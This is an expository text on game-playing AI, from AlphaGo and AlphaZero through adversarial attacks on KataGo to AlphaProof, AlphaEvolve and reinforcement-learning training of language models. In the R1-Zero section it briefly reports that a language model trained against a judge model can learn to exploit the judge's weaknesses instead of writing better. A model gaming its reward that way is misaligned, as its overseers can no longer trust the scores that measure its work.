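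When a simulation reached the edge of the tree, the value network estimated the position's value and the fast network played the game to the end. AlphaGo gave the two results equal weight, using a mixing rule described in *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021), a review of the method. For example, if the estimate was 0.6 and the game ended in a win, which counts as 1, the combined value was 0.8. AlphaGo then used this value to update the average for each move on the path. When its time ran out, it played the move it had tried most often.

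AlphaGo's search worked better with the policy network trained on human games than with the stronger one from self-play. The likely reason, according to *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025), is that people choose among a variety of promising moves, while self-play had trained the other network to concentrate on a single best move, even though a search needs several candidates to compare.

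### The matches with Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

AlphaGo won 499 of 500 games against other Go programs while running on one machine with 48 processors and eight graphics chips. DeepMind also built a version that ran on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips. In October 2015, AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none behind closed doors in London, becoming the first program to beat a professional without a handicap.

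In March 2016 a stronger version of AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in Seoul and won four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game astonished commentators. AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally above an opposing one on the fifth line from the edge, although players learn to make this kind of move only on the third or fourth line. In an interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver, who led the project, recalled that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. DeepMind said that the policy network had estimated the chance of a human playing the move at about one in 10,000.

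Silver considers the move a clear case of computer creativity. In interviews with The Washington Post, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos also called it creative, but the AI entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan credited the programmers. AlphaGo did not copy the move from its training games. It chose the move through search, although a network that had learned from people favored other moves. Professionals now use the idea.

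Lee won the fourth game after an equally unexpected move, move 78. Hassabis wrote during the game that AlphaGo had made a mistake on move 79 but that its estimate of its chances of winning did not fall until about move 87.

A five-game match leaves some doubt about which player is stronger, as the six-game Deep Blue match did, but AlphaGo's later results removed that doubt. An improved version won 60 fast online games in a row against leading professionals, and in May 2017 it beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, three games to none.

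Silver and Hassabis wrote that experts had predicted it would take at least another ten years for a computer to beat an elite Go professional, and *Learning to Play* gives a similar figure. Neither cites a survey, but individual forecasts support them. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who named Monte Carlo tree search and wrote one of the best Go programs, told Wired "maybe ten years", but added that he did not like making predictions. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui the following year.

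Coulom and others knew the existing Go programs well but underestimated what neural networks would add to them. Simon and Newell had made the opposite mistake about chess, predicting a computer champion thirty years too early. The mistake about Go is a reason to distrust confident forecasts that a problem will stay unsolved, but it can't be used to predict when any other problem will be solved.

### What AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero removed

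AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, used no human games or hand-chosen facts about captures and ladders, and it did not evaluate positions by playing simulated games to the end. A single network took in the current position, the recent moves and whose turn it was, and produced a probability for every move and an estimate of the winner.

The program began with random moves and improved by using its search as a teacher. For each move in a self-play game, it ran 1,600 simulations. Training then adjusted the network to reduce this quantity:

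loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

In the first part, z is the result of the game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and v is the network's prediction. If v was 0.2 and the player won, the error is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. In the second part, π(a) is the share of simulations in which the search tried move a, and p(a) is the probability the network had given that move. If the search spent 80% of its simulations on a move that the network had rated at 50%, training raises the network's probability for that move. The next search then starts from better suggestions, so it finds better moves for the network to learn. The full formula also has a small penalty for large weights, which keeps the network from fitting its examples too closely.

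Self-play also supplies an opponent of the right strength, which matters because a beginner learns little from losing to a champion. AlphaGo Zero always faced a player about as good as itself, so the problems became harder as it improved. Ilya Sutskever, then research director at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that in self-play "you can never rest, you must always improve".

*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* reports that AlphaGo Zero, after training for three days and 4.9 million games, won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. In a 40-day run, Silver says, it rediscovered the standard corner openings that people had refined over many centuries, then dropped some for its own variations. Professionals now study those variations.

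AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, removed several features that suited only Go. For example, AlphaGo Zero had used the fact that a Go position means the same after a rotation or reflection, which is not true in chess. AlphaZero also used almost the same settings for every game. DeepMind trained each version for 700,000 steps, using 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to generate games and 64 more to train the network.

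| Game | Training time before AlphaZero passed the opponent named | Opponent in the 100-game match | AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 4 hours (Stockfish) | Stockfish | 28, 72, 0 |
| Shogi | Under 2 hours (Elmo) | Elmo | 90, 2, 8 |
| Go | 8 hours (the AlphaGo that beat Lee) | AlphaGo Zero after three days | 60, 0, 40 |

In chess, AlphaZero scored 64 points out of 100 against Stockfish, an Elo lead of about 100 points. It examined 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, but its network directed the search to a few good lines. Silver and colleagues noted that Shannon had proposed this kind of selective search in 1950.

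Chess programmers objected that the match had handicapped Stockfish, which had little memory for storing positions and a fixed minute for every move. DeepMind held another match in which Stockfish had 32 times as much memory and the time limits were normal. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the other 839.

### What the programs still needed

AlphaZero's developers trained it without human games, but they still supplied the rules. The program used them to work out exactly what position would follow each move, both in its search and in millions of practice games. The developers also built in tree search and designed a separate way of representing the board and moves for each game. The psychologist Gary Marcus argued in 2018 that the program was therefore a mixture of learning and human knowledge. His argument limits the claim that AlphaZero learned everything from scratch.

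DeepMind soon loosened one of these requirements with its next program, MuZero, which learned to predict the consequences of its moves instead of being given the rules to use in its search. But MuZero still learned from huge numbers of games in an exact simulator, which enforced the rules and reported the result.

Accurate simulators are harder to build outside games. Chelsea Finn, who worked on robot arms at the University of California, Berkeley, told Quanta Magazine that all these results came from settings "where you can perfectly simulate the world". A robot arm could learn basic physics in her simulators, but they lacked the details of touch it needed to screw on a bottle cap.

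AlphaGo Zero played so many games of Go in three days that a person playing ten a day would need more than 1,300 years to match it. In *AI and Play, Part 2*, the historian Hansen Hsu (2020) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, considers reinforcement learning too inefficient to reach human-level intelligence because people cannot speed up time. For a company, though, inefficient practice is a problem only where practice is slow, expensive or dangerous. With a good simulator, the company can train a program once and copy it as often as it likes.

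### OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

After Go, researchers turned to video games in which players act continuously and cannot see everything. OpenAI Five controlled all five characters on a team in Dota 2. OpenAI said that by April 2019 the program had practised for the equivalent of about 45,000 years in ten months.

OpenAI first simplified Dota 2 for its program, OpenAI Five, by limiting the choice of characters and leaving out fights with Roshan, a powerful monster that teams take risks to kill. It kept the limit on characters but lifted most of the other restrictions before a 2018 event at which the program lost to professionals. In April 2019 the program beat OG, the world champions, but one team of public players later won ten games in a row against it.

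DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, in which players gather resources, build armies and fight on a map that is partly hidden. DeepMind reported that each program in its first group had practised for up to 200 years of playing time. In closed matches, AlphaStar won all ten games against two professionals, TLO and MaNa. These games used one map and one of the three types of army. The program could also view all the visible parts of the map at once, while a person has to move a camera around. DeepMind then trained a version that had to move the camera too, and MaNa beat it in a live game.

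One game cannot show how much the camera mattered, because MaNa had also had time to study the program. Later in 2019, DeepMind reported that a new version with a camera and limits on its speed ranked above 99.8% of active players on the official European servers, using all three armies. AlphaStar's strength therefore had not come only from faster information, though this version was not clearly better than the best professionals.

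### Whether a match with a machine can be fair

Canaan and colleagues argue that a completely fair match between a person and a machine is impossible. They distinguish seven ways in which the two sides can differ:

| Kind of fairness | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Do both receive the same information? | The first AlphaStar did not need to move a camera. |
| Output | Can both act in the same ways and at the same speed? | OpenAI Five could give exact orders without using a mouse. |
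| Experience | Have both practised equally? | AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days. |
| Knowledge | Do both have the same reference material? | Deep Blue could look up openings and endings during play. |
| Computing power | Can both calculate equally fast? | AlphaGo could play out thousands of games before moving. |
| Psychology | Do fear and tiredness affect both? | Ke Jie thought psychology might be "the weakest part of human beings". |
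| Common sense | Do both know the same things about the world? | People expect coins in a video game to be good and fire to be bad. |

Common sense gives people an advantage, while most of the other differences usually favour the machine. Removing all these differences would require building the equivalent of a human being, with a human history. Canaan and colleagues conclude that success in a single game cannot establish human-level intelligence.

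Their conclusion would hold even for a perfectly fair match, because such a match would still test only one game. Partly fair matches can be informative, since researchers can change one condition at a time and measure the effect, as DeepMind began to do with AlphaStar's camera.

Fairness also matters less when judging whether a machine is useful. Canaan and colleagues point out that employers may want abilities that seem unfair in a game, such as acting very quickly or reading vast amounts of information. But they add that superhuman performance is of little use for replacing workers if the machine costs several times as much as hiring a person.

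### How weak players beat a superhuman Go program

KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero did. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues looked for weaknesses in KataGo by training other programs to beat it. These attackers learned by playing against a copy of KataGo that did not itself learn from the games, and they could query its network to see how it would respond to any position.

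The first attacker won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. These wins were close to a technicality, and a simple restriction on passing stopped the attack completely.

A second attacker exploited a deeper fault by letting KataGo form a large ring of connected stones, then slowly surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo often estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until just before the capture. The attacker won all 1,048 games when KataGo did not search and 95.7% when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move, which makes it much stronger than any person. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million simulations per move, which can take more than an hour.

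The attacker was a poor Go player, and amateurs beat it. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned the trick from the attacker's games and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his online games against a top-ranked KataGo program. In one game, he won even after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would normally be almost certain to beat anyone.

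These results also show a limit of the Elo rating, which always makes the higher-rated player the favourite. KataGo beats professionals, the attacker beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the attacker, so no single scale of strength can represent all three results. A rating from ordinary games can therefore be accurate against ordinary opponents but badly wrong against one looking for a weakness.

KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training. The original attacker then lost nearly all its games, but after further training it won 47% of games against the updated KataGo at 4,096 simulations per move. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions and tried two more defences. They alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. They also built a new Go program with a different type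 of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the usual type had caused the fault.

| Defence | KataGo's or the new program's simulations per move | Win rate of a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Added ring positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91%, with a new trick |
| Added ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

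The defences did help. Another attacker trained against the nine-round version won 81% of games at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096. Attackers also took more compute to train. But each defence worked much better against attacks the program had already faced than against new ones, even when the new attack was a ring with a slightly different shape.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play may be the cause. A program that trains only against copies of itself may never face a ring attack, because neither side has learned how to exploit one. They expect robustness to be even harder to achieve in open-ended work, where there are more ways to fail. The win rates do not predict errors in ordinary use, because most customers are not looking for ways to make a program fail. The rates are more relevant to jobs such as fraud detection, where some people have a reason to look.

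### What the failures show about understanding

KataGo's network must have learned patterns that apply far beyond its training games. Go has about 10^170 possible positions, so most positions in the middle of a game are new to KataGo, yet it usually judges them better than professionals do. But it did not learn a general rule for when a group of stones is safe, or it would have applied the rule to rings. It still had trouble with rings after training on many examples, though people can explain the danger to a novice in a few sentences.

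A simpler case is the video game Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. In *Schema Networks* (2017), Ken Kansky and colleagues at the company Vicarious trained a standard reinforcement-learning program to play it. When they changed the game slightly, for example by moving the paddle a little closer to the bricks, the program's performance dropped sharply. A person who understood that the paddle has to meet the ball would adjust quickly.

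The company was promoting a rival method, and the program had practised on only one layout, so training on many layouts might have prevented the failure. But the program's high score on the original game had not revealed the weakness, because a player can score well there either by tracking where the ball will meet the paddle or by learning responses that work only at one height. Testing the program on the changed version could show which it had learned.

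Marcus made a similar complaint about the Go programs, which could not play variants of the game without further training. A human champion could play on a smaller board or try to lose on purpose. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has observed that people tend to assume a program that performs well has such abilities too.

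## What the Go programs contributed outside games (2016–2026)

In March 2026, ten years after AlphaGo's victory in Seoul, Hassabis listed the scientific work he traces back to it. The list includes AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins; AlphaProof, which proves mathematical statements; and AlphaEvolve, which designs algorithms.

This is a better case for games than anyone could make for Deep Blue, whose chips only played chess. But a game project can contribute to later work in several ways:

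- The same program does a new job.
- Developers use the same method to train a new program.
- The same people and hardware move to a new project.
- The victory attracts money, or gives people the confidence to try something harder.

Nobody has applied a trained Go network to proteins or proofs. A method used in both Go programs and other systems is the best evidence that progress on Go was also progress on something else, because skilled staff, fast chips and publicity could have come from any large, successful project.

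### AlphaFold 2

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In a 2020 contest, AlphaFold 2 predicted shapes that laboratories had worked out but not yet published. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) report in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that its median error was 0.96 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), against 2.8 for the next best entry. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.

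AlphaFold 2 learned mainly from a public archive of protein structures that biologists had worked out. It took in a protein's amino acid sequence, along with similar sequences from related proteins, and predicted the position of each atom. Training reduced the difference between its predictions and the structures found in the laboratory. It did not play against an opponent, learn from rewards by trial and error, or use tree search.

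One step does resemble self-play. DeepMind used a trained network to predict the structures of about 350,000 other proteins, kept the most confident predictions, and trained a new network on both these and the laboratory structures. The new network therefore learned partly from a program's output, as AlphaGo Zero did. But in Go the rules determined who had won each practice game, and nothing comparable checked the predicted structures. Jumper and colleagues also report that the network was highly accurate even without this step.

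In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis compares the roughly 10^300 possible shapes of an average protein to the possible positions in Go. He says that in both cases a network learns which tiny fraction is worth considering. But AlphaFold 2 calculates one structure and refines it by passing it through the network several times, rather than comparing candidate shapes the way AlphaGo compares moves.

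The people and hardware did carry over from the Go programs. Silver and Hassabis are among the paper's authors, and DeepMind trained the network on Google's specialised AI chips. In *Starting at Go* (2023), the biologist James Rothman also credits decades of laboratory work and earlier statistical methods.

The evidence that AlphaGo gave DeepMind the confidence to attempt protein folding comes mostly from Hassabis's recollection. Games may also have helped DeepMind financially, since Google bought the laboratory in January 2014, a month after it published its first Atari results. But the AlphaGo match in Seoul took place two years later, so it could not have influenced the sale.

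### AlphaTensor

AlphaTensor, by contrast, used AlphaZero's method directly to search for faster ways to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices in the usual way takes eight multiplications, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. A 4 × 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 × 2 grid of 2 × 2 blocks, so using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

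*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) turned the search for these algorithms into a single-player game. The board is a three-dimensional array of numbers that represents the calculation still to be done. Each move subtracts a simple piece from the array, corresponds to one multiplication and carries a one-point penalty. The game ends when every number is zero. A finished game therefore gives a correct algorithm, and fewer moves mean fewer multiplications.

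AlphaTensor chose which moves to examine with almost the same formula as AlphaGo. But it had more than 10^12 possible moves at each turn, so it considered only a sample generated by its network. DeepMind also trained it on five million artificial examples. These were easy to make by starting from the solution, because adding up randomly chosen pieces produces a problem that those pieces solve.

The program found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. In ordinary arithmetic, it cut the multiplications needed to multiply a 4 × 5 matrix by a 5 × 5 matrix from 80 to 76. When DeepMind added running time to the score, it also found algorithms that ran faster on particular chips.

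Not all of AlphaTensor's records lasted. It reduced the number of multiplications needed to multiply two 5 × 5 matrices in binary arithmetic from 98 to 96, but within days Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer reached 95 with a method that used no neural network.

### AlphaProof

Hassabis calls AlphaProof the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's design. It works in Lean, a computer language for writing proofs that a program can check step by step. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, explain how they treated a proof as a game:

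1. The position is a list of what the program knows and what it still has to prove.
2. A move is a short Lean command. Lean carries it out and works out the new position.
3. Each move costs one point, which encourages short proofs.
4. A neural network suggests moves and estimates how many points the rest of the proof will cost. A tree search uses both to decide what to try next.

When a proof splits into several parts, AlphaProof gives the position the value of its hardest part, as minimax would if an opponent chose which part the program had to prove.

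Go always starts from an empty board, but mathematics has no single starting position from which a program could reach every problem. DeepMind therefore used a language model to turn about one million written problems into some 80 million statements in Lean, a formal proof language, for AlphaProof to train on. Even a mistranslated problem was useful, because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove it. AlphaProof also started with far more human knowledge than AlphaZero, having trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of code and mathematics and then on 300,000 steps from human proofs.

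At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest. Together with a separate geometry program, it solved four of the six problems and earned a silver medallist's score. People had translated the problems into Lean, and the program needed days of computing, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

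For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated variations of each problem and trained on them before trying again. On two sets of test problems, this raised the share it solved by 15 percentage points compared with a long search alone.

In 2025 Deep Think, a mode of Google's language model Gemini, reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Demis Hassabis describes its approach as inspired by AlphaGo. He told James Manyika that the model translates each problem into a formal language, but DeepMind said in its July announcement that the model had worked in ordinary language from start to finish. The announcement gave too little detail about the training to show how closely Deep Think resembles AlphaGo.

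### Industrial uses

DeepMind used MuZero, its successor to AlphaZero, to compress video. An encoder has to keep a video within a size limit, so using more data on a quiet opening leaves less for fast action later. In *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression* (Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues, 2022), MuZero chose one of 256 settings for each frame.

DeepMind then had to define a win, because some videos are harder to compress than others. It compared each new attempt with MuZero's average past results on the same video. If both met the size limit, the new attempt won by having better picture quality. Otherwise, it won by exceeding the limit by less. On 3,062 five-second clips, MuZero's files were on average 6.28% smaller than those made with the encoder's standard method at the same measured quality. DeepMind also reported a reduction of about 4% on part of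 YouTube's live traffic.

DeepMind's work on data-centre cooling drew much less on Go. In July 2016, four months after the Seoul match, the company announced that AI had cut the energy used to cool a Google data centre by up to 40%. The system used neural networks trained on past sensor readings to predict energy efficiency, without self-play or tree search. Jim Gao, a Google engineer, had published an early version of the idea in 2014, before AlphaGo beat any professional.

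Chip layout looks more like a game. In 2021, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google described a reinforcement-learning program that placed blocks of circuitry on a chip one at a time and was scored on estimated wire length and crowding. They reported that it produced layouts at least as good as those of human engineers in under six hours, and Google used it in designing its AI chips.

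Researchers still dispute how much the chip program helped. In 2023 Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, found that older methods often did better. The Google team replied that the critics had skipped an important stage of training and used too little computing power. *Nature* attached a warning to the original paper while it investigated, then removed the warning in 2024.

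AlphaEvolve has the widest range of uses. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes it as a loop in which a language model changes the better programs in a collection and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the new versions. The model then makes further changes to the high-scoring programs.

AlphaEvolve searches for high scores, as AlphaGo did, but it is an evolutionary algorithm, a type of method much older than AlphaGo. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source program of the same type that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. Its developers had AlphaEvolve's example to follow, but their success suggests that the approach does not depend on experience with Go.

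According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), one of the program's scheduling rules frees up an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Another change made one operation in Gemini 23% faster but shortened training by only 1%, presumably because that operation accounts for little of the training time.

AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method. Andreas Rosowski had published a method with 46 in 2019, but it requires a × b to equal b × a. That is not generally true when a and b are matrices, so his method, unlike Strassen's, cannot be applied to the blocks of a larger matrix.

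### Training language models on answers a computer can check

Reinforcement learning now also trains language models to solve problems in mathematics and code. A well-documented example is R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Guo, Yang and colleagues describe its training in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). They started with an existing language model, which wrote 16 answers to each question. A computer then checked each answer by comparing the final result with the known solution, for mathematics, or by running the model's code on a set of tests.

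Training compared each answer's reward, r, with the rewards for the other answers to the same question:

advantage = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose four of the 16 answers are right and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. (This leaves out a less important reward for setting out the answer correctly.) The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

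If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The developers therefore need questions that the model gets right only some of the time. In Go, self-play provides suitable difficulty because the program's opponent is about as strong as it is.

R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The model wrote 512 answers at each of 10,400 steps, about 5.3 million in total. AlphaGo Zero played a similar number of games in its three-day training run.

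AlphaGo Zero and R1-Zero both had a clear score and could make millions of attempts without harming anyone. But R1-Zero depended on what it had learned from text, while AlphaGo Zero started from random moves. DeepSeek's researchers first tried the same kind of training on smaller models and saw no meaningful improvement. R1-Zero also needed someone to supply questions with known answers. The computer checked only the final answer to a mathematics problem, so the model could earn full reward for a lucky guess or for faulty reasoning that Lean would have rejected.

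*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's researchers also tried AlphaGo's tree search. They divided answers into parts and used a second network to judge which partial answers were promising. But a model can continue a text in vastly more ways than a player can continue a game, and when the researchers limited the number of continuations, the search could get stuck on mediocre solutions. They also struggled to train a network to judge half-finished reasoning, while AlphaGo's improvement had depended on a network that judged Go positions well.

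They cautioned that their failure did not prove the approach could not work, and others have kept trying. *DeepSearch* (2025) describes a training method that treats each block of 256 tokens as one move and searches up to about 64 moves deep. Longer blocks left fewer branches to explore and made the search less likely to find a correct solution.

R1's training therefore draws less on AlphaGo's search than on other work on reinforcement learning. Its learning rule is a simpler version of PPO, which OpenAI published in 2017. OpenAI tested PPO on simulated robots and Atari games, then used it to train OpenAI Five to play Dota 2. Video games helped researchers develop a method that later improved language models, although OpenAI Five could only play Dota 2.

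The gains were largest on problems whose solutions a computer can check. During one stage of R1's development, training on reasoning problems raised the model's score on the mathematics examination from 59% to 74%. Its score on one test of how well it answered general requests rose from 50.1 to 55.8, while its score on another fell from 77.0 to 73.2.

DeepSeek had to use another model to judge writing. Guo and colleagues found that with longer training, a model may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses instead of writing better, so they used the judge's scores as rewards only in the last 400 training steps. They also did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because checking each attempt took too long.

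### When the methods transferred

AlphaGo's full method carried over only to problems with exact moves and an automatic score:

| Problem | What counts as a move | Automatic score | What the system shares with AlphaGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication (AlphaTensor) | Subtracting a piece from an array | Number of moves | Reinforcement learning and tree search |
| Formal proofs (AlphaProof) | A Lean command | Number of steps in a proof that Lean accepts | Reinforcement learning and tree search |
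| Video compression (MuZero) | A setting for one frame | File size and picture quality | Reinforcement learning and tree search |
| Mathematics and code (R1-Zero) | The next piece of text | Correct answer or passed tests | Reinforcement learning |
| Algorithm design (AlphaEvolve) | A change to a program | The user's scoring program | Repeated search for a higher score |
| Protein structure (AlphaFold 2) | None | Difference from a laboratory structure | Neural networks |

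Being able to score attempts seems to matter more than AlphaGo's tree search. R1-Zero and AlphaEvolve worked well without that search, but neither could have improved without some way to tell good attempts from bad ones.

A critic can reply that these successes did not show that AI could handle the real world, because people first had to make part of it look like a game. Someone had to invent a contest for video compression and produce 80 million Lean statements for AlphaProof. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. This preparation can be much of the difficulty of a problem, and the program's final score does not measure it.

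Google DeepMind, however, reported that it had set up most of its mathematical experiments with AlphaEvolve within hours. Both accounts may be right, since a scoring program that takes hours to write can reward the wrong thing, and it can take months to discover this.

Defenders answer that many valuable problems can be put in this form. Hassabis told Manyika that he looks for problems with an enormous number of possible solutions, enough data or a simulator to learn from, and a clear objective. "It turns out a lot of problems fit that description," he said. The savings in Google's data centres support his claim, because they come from a system in everyday use. AlphaEvolve also reduces the preparation needed, since its users can write a new scoring program without designing and training a new system.

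Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) gives further examples from industry. The logistics company FM Logistic used AlphaEvolve to make its routes 10.4% more efficient, saving over 15,000 kilometres a year. In a problem about running electricity grids, AlphaEvolve helped a neural network find workable solutions in over 88% of cases, up from 14%.

These are successes that a supplier chose to report, so they do not show how often the method fails. The 2025 results in mathematics are more informative because Google DeepMind also counted the problems on which AlphaEvolve made no improvement. Of more than 50 open problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75% and beat it in about 20%.

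Mathematics also provides some of the best evidence from 2026. AlphaEvolve helped mathematicians, including Terence Tao, solve problems left open by Paul Erdős. It also improved known limits on Ramsey numbers, which concern patterns that must appear in any large enough network. For example, any group of six people must include three who all know one another or three who are all strangers. One example of a group of five with neither is enough to prove that five people are too few. For larger patterns, such examples are very hard to find but much easier for a computer to check.

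These results favour the defenders, because mathematicians wanted the answers for their own sake and had not made up the problems to suit a machine. They support the critics on one point, because these problems come with exact rules and a test of success, which the freelance designer's client can't supply when asking for a website that looks "more modern".

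## Language models playing games (2023–2026)

Deep Blue could beat the world chess champion but could do nothing else. By contrast, people widely used language models for programming and office work by 2025, but the same models could not win a game of chess against a program that imitates weak amateurs.

Julian Togelius, who directs New York University's Game Innovation Lab, calls it a paradox that a model can write a playable game from one prompt but cannot play one. After updating a seven-year-old game benchmark for language models, he said of them in an interview quoted in NYU's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*: "They fail. They absolutely suck. All of them." Models have since become better at making games. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic engineer's report that Claude Fable 5.2 wrote the first version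 of a shooting game in about eight hours, without human feedback.

Skill at a game is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for useful work. It can still be evidence of ability at such work if systems that play better also tend to do the work better, which researchers can measure.

### Chess, Connect Four and the Tower of Hanoi

In August 2025 Kaggle, a data-science site that Google owns, opened Game Arena, where language models play one another in public. OpenAI's o3 won the first chess tournament, beating xAI's Grok 4 4–0 in the final. Such a tournament ranks the models but does not show how well any of them plays, since all of them may be weak.

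*ChessArena* (2025) added an outside opponent, Maia-1100, which imitates amateurs rated about 1,100. No language model won a game against it, not even o3. Some models chose illegal moves even when the prompt listed the legal ones. Others reached good positions and then played erratically instead of finishing the game.

Those models are now old, but newer ones have struggled with a much simpler game. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), three leading models each played ten games of Connect Four against each of two opponents. They won every game against an opponent that moved at random, so they could follow the rules, but they won none against Monte Carlo tree search, the method that Go programmers adopted in 2006. They lost those games after making 10.3 moves on average, although a game with perfect play lasts at least 20 moves for each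 side.

*SmartPlay* (2023) suggests one reason. It tested models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three rods, whose solution appears in many textbooks. It found that the models of the time could all recite the solution from the usual starting position, but most got lost a few moves later, once the disks were spread over all three rods. The researchers suspected that such positions were rare in the training text.

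Models also lose at games that nobody has written about. *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (2025) tested them on newly generated games against programs trained by reinforcement learning. The models rarely broke the rules and lost mostly because the other program outplayed them. In one game, OpenAI's o1 had to move its pieces along a track and past the opponent's. It left one piece on its starting square for the whole game and its own side undefended, and the opponent's pieces got past.

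### Togelius and colleagues on unseen games

Togelius and colleagues argue in a 2026 paper that the famous victories came from systems tuned to one game, which often fail when its rules or appearance change slightly. They propose testing whether a system can play and win the top 100 games on Steam or Apple's App Store without having trained on any of them, and with only as much playing time as a person would need. NYU Tandon puts that time at perhaps tens of hours for a skilled player.

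Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quotes the paper's view that this is a challenge "we are nowhere near solving and not even seriously attempting". According to the article, a reinforcement-learning program may need four million key presses, or about 37 hours of continuous play, to finish a game, while people usually work out new mechanics in under ten hours. The comparison is uneven because finishing a game takes more than working out how it operates. Experiments that give people and AI the same game and the same time provide stronger evidence of people's advantage.

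Togelius and colleagues explain the models' success at programming by treating programming as a game. A programming language has exact rules, a set of tests can define the goal, and an error message arrives within seconds. Developers have also trained models on enormous amounts of code. The training data includes a lot of text about video games, but few records of what happened on the screen after each button press.

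R1-Zero's gains in mathematics and code fit this explanation. But the explanation covers only part of a programmer's job, because customers' goals can be vague and some faults appear months after the tests have passed.

The comparison also supports the case for games. If programming is a game, then skill at one game has turned out to be worth a lot of money. Chess and programming both have exact rules, so exact rules can't explain why chess skill is useless to employers. A more obvious difference is that people want programs but have no use for chess moves.

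### Tests made from unfamiliar games

Ying and colleagues built their AI GameStore from simplified versions of popular games, partly to avoid the copyright and technical problems of using the originals. They started with 7,500 titles from the App Store and Steam and kept well-rated ones that a person could play within a few minutes and a computer could score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the simplified versions, and people played them and asked for corrections. Each game took about half an hour to make, and the first set had 100 games.

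The human baseline came from 106 people recruited online. Each played ten of the games for two minutes per game, without having seen them before. Seven models got the same two minutes of game time, but the game paused after each second of play while the model decided what to do. Including these pauses, the models took 12 to 18 times as long as people.

The best model scored 8.5% of the human median. That figure is a geometric mean, which punishes complete failures heavily. Suppose a model scores 30% of the human median on two games and 1% on a third. The ordinary average is about 20%, but the geometric mean is

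(30 × 30 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 9.7%

The models achieved almost nothing on roughly 30–40% of the games, reached roughly 10–30% of the human level on most of the others, and beat the median person at a few easy ones. They did worst on games that demanded memory, planning or working out how the game operated. Togelius and colleagues wrote that a language model facing an unseen game meets "almost certain failure", which is right about winning but too strong about making progress.

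These scores are for GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models that their makers have since replaced. The test is also weak evidence about learning over tens of hours, since nobody played a game for more than two minutes.

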